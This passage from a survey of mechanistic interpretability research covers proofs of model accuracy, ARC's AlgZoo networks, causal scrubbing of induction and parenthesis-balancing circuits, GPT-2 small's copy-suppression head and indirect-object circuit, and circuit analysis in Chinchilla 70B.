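More recent corrections concern how the neurons work together and why training produces them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims a full mechanistic interpretation of a two-layer network without attention, mostly for sums modulo 23. Each neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the network sums their outputs. The paper also argues that frequencies compete within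 each neuron during training until one wins. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, August 2026) showed that a neuron trained alone on this task need not settle on one frequency. This doesn't contradict what researchers have seen in larger trained networks, but it limits the explanation of how training produces it.

### From an explanation to a proof

An ablation measures a model's performance only on the inputs researchers test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to use explanations of models to prove guarantees about their performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

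The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by one, so a 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as a 37.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a model's weights. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on one of the 151 models therefore proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program needs. They wrote 102 versions, of which three show the pattern.

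| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. Its bound is exact, but it requires no understanding of the model, and each number added to the list multiplies the computation by 64.

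The second proof uses the model's structure to check far fewer cases. For the input 5, 40, 12, 30, the program checks simplified inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number, such as 5, 40, 5, 30 and 12, 40, 12, 30. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. If it gets any of them wrong, the proof counts the original as wrong, even though the model may answer it correctly. This is one reason the bound falls to 95.3%.

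The third proof replaces more of the calculation with statements about the mechanism, such as that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. These statements are only approximately true, so the proof has to assume the worst-case values for whatever they leave out. The bound becomes even looser when the proof makes this assumption separately for each part of the model. Suppose one part adds 5 to the right answer's lead on some inputs and subtracts 1 on the others, while a second part does the reverse. The lead is always 4. A proof that treats each part separately must assume −1 from both, which gives a lead of −2, so it can't certify any input.

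Small errors can make a bound useless in the same way. The matrix that determines attention is very close to a single pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next one, but the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, this will be a much bigger problem for deep models than for their one-layer ones.

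A bound of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the explanation is 30% wrong. Setting one supposedly unimportant part of the attention calculation to zero left average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%. In an ordinary ablation study, this would have counted as a success, but the proof also requires a reason why the unexplained parts can never do harm.

The bounds still partly reflect how good an explanation is. Among proofs of the same type and length, models whose attention matrix was closer to the single pattern tended to get tighter bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses such bounds to choose between rival explanations of networks that learn more general operations than modular addition. Its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than the earlier ones. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes, the method rewards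 both accuracy and simplicity, which few other tests do. However, Gross and colleagues learned little new about their models from it, and they could not find a shortcut for the part that copies the number.

They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea with even smaller models.

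### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in early 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC believes the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. It acknowledges earlier attempts at full understanding, such as work on modular addition and on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding most of the networks in *AlgZoo*.

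The family of models that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each:

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

Here x_t is the next number, h_t contains the neurons' current values, the two W's are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position. ARC's main test case reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons, with 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters. It is right on 95.3% of random lists.

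For ARC, explaining such a model means estimating its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. An explanation passes if its estimate is at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. For example, running the 432-parameter model on 10,000 random lists takes about 30 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC averages the errors over many versions of the model, because a single estimate could be close by luck.

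The second test is stricter, and ARC uses it to define full understanding. It measures how surprising the facts in an explanation are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss coming up heads. It then adds any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy. The total should be no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation that only lists a huge number of lucky coincidences fails, even if all of them are true.

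A model with two neurons and ten parameters passes both tests. Its input is two numbers, so its task is to pick the smaller one. The difference between its two scores is a simple linear function of the inputs in each of six regions, and ARC checked all six. The analysis predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to get as close. The surprise totals 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in four of the regions, and 22 for near-equalities in the other two. ARC finds it plausible that training supplied about that much selection, so it is fairly comfortable calling the analysis a full understanding.

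The next model has 32 parameters, and an explanation that checked every region would already be too long. ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries, and the result roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model, but is less sure than it was about the previous one.

The 432-parameter model has far too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for features instead. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Another tracks how much the most recent number raised that maximum. A third approximately computes how far the most recent number is below the largest so far, and two more do the same but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is removed. ARC also built a network by hand that does this for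 all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

But the handmade network needs 22 neurons, while the trained one has only 16. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. The five it understands have few strong connections, a property that researchers impose on weight-sparse models, while most of the other eleven have many. ARC also hasn't worked out how the small errors in its approximations add up, so it can't use what it knows to produce a competitive estimate of the accuracy. It says matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough. On 31 August 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton still described models from this collection as uninterpreted (Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*).

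*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a related problem. Its method tracks how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs, and is more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. But those networks have random weights. Expected outputs are harder to estimate for a trained network, because training may have arranged its weights in ways that averages over random weights don't capture.

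ARC's target may not be the right one, because a program could estimate a model's accuracy perfectly without helping people understand how the model works. ARC also says that "interpretability" may not be the best word for its approach. A partial account like ARC's could reasonably satisfy someone who only wants to know what most of the neurons do. But it doesn't explain why the trained model is wrong on nearly 5% of lists, and a safety researcher would want to understand those errors.

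ARC argues that we practically have to fully understand these models before we can fully understand language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This seems mostly right, although a large model may have room to do the task more tidily than a model with only 16 neurons.

Small size helps, and in the first two cases researchers could even try every input, but it doesn't guarantee a full explanation. ARC's lists contain arbitrary real numbers, so even the ten-parameter model has infinitely many possible inputs. The difficulty also doesn't simply grow with the number of parameters. The modular addition transformer has roughly 227,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the model that ARC can't explain, but most of its neurons are variations on one pattern, so a single formula covers hundreds of them. ARC has found no such pattern in most of the 16 neurons in its unexplained model.

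## Attention heads for induction and copy suppression

A short description of an attention head can fit a few examples and still miss most of what the head does on ordinary text. Researchers have measured this gap for induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, and for a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words.

### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, "ley" is a good guess for the next token. Induction is the rule of predicting B after a sequence of the form A B … A. The rule doesn't require any knowledge of the name, so it even works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

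The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, describes a two-head circuit that carries out this rule. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to it, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. It then copies the values from those positions.

In the circuit, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The residual stream at the first "ley" therefore also records that the preceding token was "urs". When the model reaches the second "urs", the induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches this record. The head then attends to the first "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

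Induction heads form at the same point in training that models suddenly get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The evidence that the heads produce this improvement is strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but correlational for larger models with MLPs.

### Causal scrubbing on a two-layer model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, part of Redwood Research's 2022 work on the method, tests this account on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer behave like induction heads. The model's loss was 0.160 on the test examples and 0.213 when these two heads ran on unrelated text, a difference of 0.053 that the account has to explain.

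It makes three claims about the induction heads. Their queries depend only on the current token, and their values only on the token at the position they attend to. Their keys depend only on the previous-token head, which always passes on the token just before. The test works as follows:

1. Take a text with a known next token, and pick a second text at random.
2. Compute everything that the account calls relevant from the first text. For the query, this is the embedding of the current token.
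3. Compute everything else that feeds into the induction heads from the second text. The query still includes the output of the first layer, for example, but on the wrong text.
4. Run the induction heads on this mixture and the rest of the model on the first text, and measure the loss on the first text's next token.
5. Repeat this for many texts and average the losses.

The loss rose from 0.160 to about 0.194, so the account recovered only 35% of the difference. If the account were complete, the loss would have stayed at 0.160, because the second text would have replaced only information that the induction heads don't use.

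Redwood then added to the explanation step by step. The table shows the share recovered when the test scrubs the queries, keys and values separately and all three together.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
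| Add three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account leaves out most of the first layer. Many heads in that layer attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to rely on this. Using three tokens allows for an induction head that attends more strongly when several tokens in a row match. Three first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. All copies have the same embedding, so these heads produce nearly the same output as if they attended only to the current token. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe.

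In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the other three. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This pattern may not hold for larger explanations. If it did, an explanation could do badly as a whole even if each part scored well. For example, one with 20 parts that each scored 97% would score only about 54% overall.

Redwood measured the 89% score only on predictions after tokens for which induction is often useful, and scores are lower when all tokens are included. The refined account mostly describes where the induction heads get their information, and is less specific about how they use it. An account can also score higher by being less specific. When Redwood left the previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies unscrubbed, the score was 91%, but that version described less of what those heads do.

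Redwood asked some of the researchers who had described induction heads to guess the standard account's score, which was low, and their guesses were roughly right. They evidently regarded the two-head account as a simplification, although it is easy to mistake for a full explanation.

### Why 72% can be worse than a constant guess

Causal scrubbing can also test claims about what an activation represents. Redwood used it this way on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model has three layers with two heads each and is right 99.99% of the time on random strings.

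According to Redwood's explanation, two heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. A third head checks that no parenthesis closes before a matching one has opened. If this is right, researchers can replace the third head's output with its output on any other string that gives the same result on that check. They then apply the same reasoning to everything that feeds into the head, working back to the input. When they tested the most detailed version, a single run combined parts of up to 51 strings.

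The explanation recovered 93% of the loss when it covered only what the three heads compute, and 72% when it also covered how they get their information. But according to the table, a guess that ignores the string would score higher.

| Predictor | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Detailed explanation | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
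| Model's answers matched with random strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The constant guess gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced, because 26% of the strings are. Its loss is −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573. The loss at the zero point of the scale is much higher, because the model's predictions are extremely confident and matching them with the wrong strings produces a huge loss.

Redwood Research chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, which a constant guess doesn't do. The scrubbed model is also right more often than the constant guess. Its loss is higher because it is very confident even when it is wrong, and Redwood expected that a simple adjustment to its confidence would fix this. So the explanation contains information about the model. But a reader who sees only "72%" would hardly expect a loss twice that of a constant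 guess, and the researchers later said they should have included the comparison.

### How a false explanation can pass

Errors that cancel out can give a false explanation a perfect score under causal scrubbing too. Suppose the task is to say whether two bits differ, and a bad model always answers with the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Someone claims the model uses only the second bit. Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and picks the first at random, so the scrubbed model is also wrong half the time. The average error is unchanged, so the false explanation scores 100%.

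Researchers can catch this by comparing the errors on each input instead of the averages. The problem is more likely when a model does its task badly, because the scrubbed model then has more room to improve on some inputs and get worse on others. Language models are especially prone to it because no model can predict the next token of ordinary text perfectly.

The method also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. An explanation can be wrong even when the correlation is strong. Redwood first claimed that two of the parenthesis heads only compare the number of opening and closing parentheses, and this version scored 88%. The score rose to 93% when Redwood added the check for an opening parenthesis at the start, but no one could have told from the 88% alone what was missing.

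Another kind of false positive can arise when a model applies a crude rule everywhere and uses other heads to suppress it where it fails. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing heads only hurt performance. If researchers test the explanation on such inputs and leave out those heads, the rule seems to explain more of the model's performance than it does.

Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary make an explanation more specific in whichever ways hurt its score most. This would force researchers to mention every mechanism that matters, but it would also make the test harder to run. Many explanations already do badly on the ordinary version.

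### Shlegeris's second thoughts

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the project was having thought he knew what the scores meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation with a score of 95% basically correct. The actual scores were low enough that he thought "partially correct" was a better description, and he didn't know whether a partially correct explanation was good enough for safety work or practically worthless.

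He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. For example, researchers could try to use an explanation to construct inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Causal scrubbing would still help them search for explanations, but an explanation's success would depend on the practical test.

In a later review in the comments on Redwood Research's main post, he was more pessimistic. He still considered causal scrubbing by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that interpretability research wouldn't produce one. He described the project's main contribution as negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He was glad it did, and wished it had never worked on interpretability at all.

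Shlegeris also guessed that few others adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, which in his view they are. He also thought the field wasn't very interested in checking whether its explanations are faithful. Another commenter replied that people had used causal scrubbing on toy models with decent success, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well.

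Redwood's results are weak evidence that faithful explanations of larger models are impossible. Both of its models were tiny, and a few additions to the explanation of induction raised its score from 35% to 89%. The results do suggest that more faithful explanations are less simple, since each addition made the explanation longer. A larger model with many more heads might need many such additions.

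### A head that suppresses copying

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. They claimed to give the most comprehensive description so far of everything a component of a language model does.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because words often recur in a text. Attention head L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score as the next token, which makes the correct answer, "war", more likely. In short, if the model is about to predict a token that is already in the text, the head suppresses it.

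The head's weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. In 85% of cases, that token was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token, and for 96% of the vocabulary it was the same token. The exceptions to suppression include many common words such as "of" and "the".

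To test the description on real text, they removed everything else from the head's direct effect on the output. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's score. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the contributions of the rest with averages. They then calculated

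effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

where D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. D_kept is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_ablated is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its average. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

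Other measures give quite different results:

| Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| KL divergence | 77% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | 61% |

The score of 45% is so much lower than 82% partly because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. L10H7 makes the model's prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and is useful only on average. Errors don't cancel between texts with KL divergence either, but it is barely affected by changes in the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, even though those changes can affect the loss.

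The last two rows of the table report tests of a more specific claim. In the 77% test, the head still used its real attention strengths for the tokens that remained, so the description didn't have to predict how strongly the head would act. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when or how much the head suppresses a token. When they recomputed its attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, the score fell to 25%. They left the head's output unchanged in this test, so all of the loss came from the attention. The 30–40% figure that Nanda gave for a more specific explanation in the 2023 dialogue doesn't appear in the paper.

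Many of the failures involved capitalised words, especially names. The head also often suppresses related tokens, such as "prison" after "prisons". Accounting for these patterns and fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary raised the score to 61%. But this adds about 100,000 fitted numbers, roughly as many as the weights the head uses to compute attention, so the description is hardly short any more.

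A high score is also less specific to copy suppression than it seems. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablations to other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50%, although none scored as high as L10H7. A wrong description could therefore score well above zero, so a score of 77% is weaker evidence for copy suppression than it would be if the other heads had scored near zero.

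Still, copy suppression seems to be the main thing L10H7 does. Most of the cases where the 61% version was furthest from the model involved capitalised words, which suggests that it was missing instances of copy suppression rather than a completely different task. The description is accurate about what the head does when it acts, but much less accurate about how strongly it will act on a new text.

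Copy suppression also partly explains why other components seem to make up for an ablated one. If researchers ablate an earlier head that copies "love", L10H7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the score of "love" by less. On a task where GPT-2 small must choose between two names, L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer accounted for 39% of this kind of compensation.

McDougall and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs in the Pythia models. They didn't work out the mechanism in these models, so their detailed evidence comes from one head in a small model.

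## Circuits for narrow tasks in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla 70B

L10H7, the head that suppresses copying, also belongs to the most studied circuit in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found 26 attention heads that are mostly responsible for producing this answer. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a model with about 600 times as many parameters.

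### One sentence through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with names, places and objects filled in at random. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit (its score) minus the wrong name's. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". It gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

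A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. According to Wang and colleagues, seven classes of heads do roughly this:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat |
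| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | varies | Replace the name movers if these are ablated |

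At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads use the information that the previous-token heads wrote at "went". This would normally lead them to predict "went" again, but here the later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this information and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The negative name movers, such as L10H7, partly undo this. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging reduces the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

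The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is the repeat and one about where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. The result is close to

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal t is 1 if correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

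### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching is the same operation as resampling ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt. It measures a component's total effect on the output but doesn't show which later components carry that effect. For example, an S-inhibition head affects the answer through the name mover heads.

Path patching isolates one route. To find out whether a head affects the queries of the name movers, researchers take these steps:

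1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Save all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head its activation from the other sentence. Freeze every other head at its original value, so that the change can't travel through them.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would compute under these conditions.
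4. Run the original sentence once more with only those queries replaced. Let everything after them respond, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked for heads that affect the final scores directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They also checked separately what each class of head does. For the name movers, they calculated what a head would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

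### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for such a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model. F(C) is the same average when only the circuit C is left and every other head is replaced by its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference.

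A faithful circuit can still leave out spare parts. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. Completeness therefore requires that

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where C∖K means the circuit without those heads. In other words, removing the same heads should do the same damage to the circuit as to the model. In the example, if K is the whole circuit that the explanation mentions, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still works.

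A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But an algorithm that built up K one head at a time, trying to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't tell from them what the circuit was missing.

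Minimality rules out heads that do nothing. For every head v in the circuit, there must be a set K of other heads for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is there because of spare parts, since removing one of two identical circuits has no effect until the other is gone too. For example, once one previous-token head is gone, removing the other lowers the logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31. All 26 heads changed it by at least 1% of the model's total, but some only just did. Two of the backup heads lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41.

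Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which is better than the full circuit's. It did worse on the completeness tests that removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but the algorithm found similarly large gaps in both circuits. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

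The 87% also depends on components that the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, although these contain about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers. Removing any one MLP after the first makes little difference, but removing all of those changes the logit difference to −1.1, so the model now gives "John" the higher logit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

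When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Four of the eight backup heads resemble name movers even before the ablation, while the rest behave in various ways, such as copying both names equally. The negative name movers also lowered the score of "Mary" less, and L10H7 even began to raise it.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it means that the question of what a head does can have two correct answers. Path patching shows that the name movers are a main source of the right answer in the intact model, but ablation shows that the model does almost as well without them. Neither result is enough to predict the other. The order of removal also matters. In one minimality test, removing the last of the three name movers raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

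Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across several model families on ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts. Some of it occurs because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its output, so removing one contribution can amplify the others. Copy suppression by L10H7 explains another part.

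It isn't clear that all of this is repair, a question that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) raises and tests on the same circuit by changing the output of two name movers by seven different amounts instead of removing it. If other heads already respond in proportion to a small change, they are probably doing what they always do, not switching on as backups. Either way, researchers who ablate one head at a time and keep only those whose removal matters can miss the heads that normally do the job.

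### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues tested the same 26-head circuit with other reasonable ablations and got scores quite different from the original 87%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also fell when they ablated heads at every word instead of leaving each head intact at the positions where the circuit uses it. Scores rose when they used more sentences to compute the averages, and when they put the names in the order "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John".

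The largest change came from ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections, so this version fits their claim best. The median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose that on two prompts the model's logit differences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.75 = 91%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower score on the real data.

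Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts. On the real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

They argue that there may be no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its true algorithm is known. It calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so a circuit can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection. Each circuit is correct for the task that its ablation helps define. For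 GPT-2 small, ablating with averages over similar sentences keeps the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads only have to account for which name it is.

### Errors that the circuit doesn't make

If the circuit is a good explanation, it should also be wrong when the model is wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100,000 prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. With the ablated heads' outputs replaced by averages, the 26-head circuit scored 96% on faithfulness and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. But it made only 15% of the model's errors and gave the right answer on the other 85%.

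With resampling, the circuit reproduced 41% of the errors, but its agreement on the other prompts fell to 91% and its faithfulness score to 64%. Automated methods had the same problem, including ones that select a circuit by how well it matches all of the model's output probabilities. Errors occur on under 1% of the prompts, so missing most of them hardly affects the average.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing heads. They added 63 pairs of a head and a sentence position to the circuit and tested it on new prompts. The larger circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, and its agreement on prompts that the model got right fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29% of the errors, so the choice of heads matters.

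The additions helped the circuit reproduce 137 more errors. In 107 of these, the circuit gave the right name again when the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object, such as "bone", with the corresponding information for "snack". The object therefore influences which person the model picks. The three-step algorithm doesn't include this influence because it uses only the names. It describes a way to solve the task, and GPT-2 small does something close to it, but with other influences that usually don't change the answer.

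The circuit may also be specific to one trained model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when swapped in from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needs three heads. Five other models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their random training seed, need two each. All six models are about 99% accurate or better. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of the five need two heads and others need three. Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation of one model fits another just because the two perform equally well.

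### Multiple choice in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose a task that only a large model could do. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from school biology to accounting, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter for 68% of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answers, so part of its problem was matching an answer to its letter. The researchers studied only this matching step, not how the model knows the answer, and used six topics where Chinchilla does well.

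The Chinchilla researchers started from the output, as Wang and colleagues had. If the final rescaling is held fixed, the scores for A, B, C and D are a sum of contributions from every head and MLP, so researchers can calculate each direct contribution from a single run, without ablation. Of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

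This is a weaker test than the one for GPT-2 small. The copied activations come from a normal run of the whole model, so they already contain the results of all the earlier computation. The test shows that the answer passes through these components near the end, but not how the model arrived at it.

If the model is asked "What colour is grass?" with the options (A) red, (B) green, (C) blue and (D) black, then according to Lieberum and colleagues, heads that they call content gatherers attend from the last token to "green" and bring information about it to that token. The correct-letter heads turn this information into a query, attend to "B" and raise its score. Other heads attend to all four letters about equally or mostly to one fixed letter. A last group probably amplifies what is already in the residual stream. The boundaries between the groups are blurred, and some of the links between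 them are guesses.

The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when Lieberum and colleagues patched them into another run. They had no satisfying explanation, but they mention unintended effects of mixing two prompts as a possible cause and suspect that later parts of the model may weaken scores that are too high. They also suspect backup behaviour elsewhere in their results. So self-repair may not be limited to small models.

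### Where the description of the letter heads fails

The researchers looked more closely at the correct-letter heads, to find out what information the queries and keys contain. They split each query q and key k into its average over many questions and the difference from that average:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The product q · k determines how much attention a letter gets. Only the last term held much information about which letter was right. Reducing the δ's from 128 dimensions to 3, using a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation, kept only 65–80% of the variation, but the heads performed just as well on questions labelled A to D.

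In these three dimensions, the keys for the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer points towards the matching corner. But four points always fit into three dimensions, so this shape partly reflects the number of options. It also doesn't show whether a corner stands for "the second item in a list" or for "the letter B".

To find out, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and compared the compressed heads with the full ones.

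| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Other punctuation, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A to D | The compressed heads recover a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | Chinchilla itself does badly, and these heads seem to contribute nothing |

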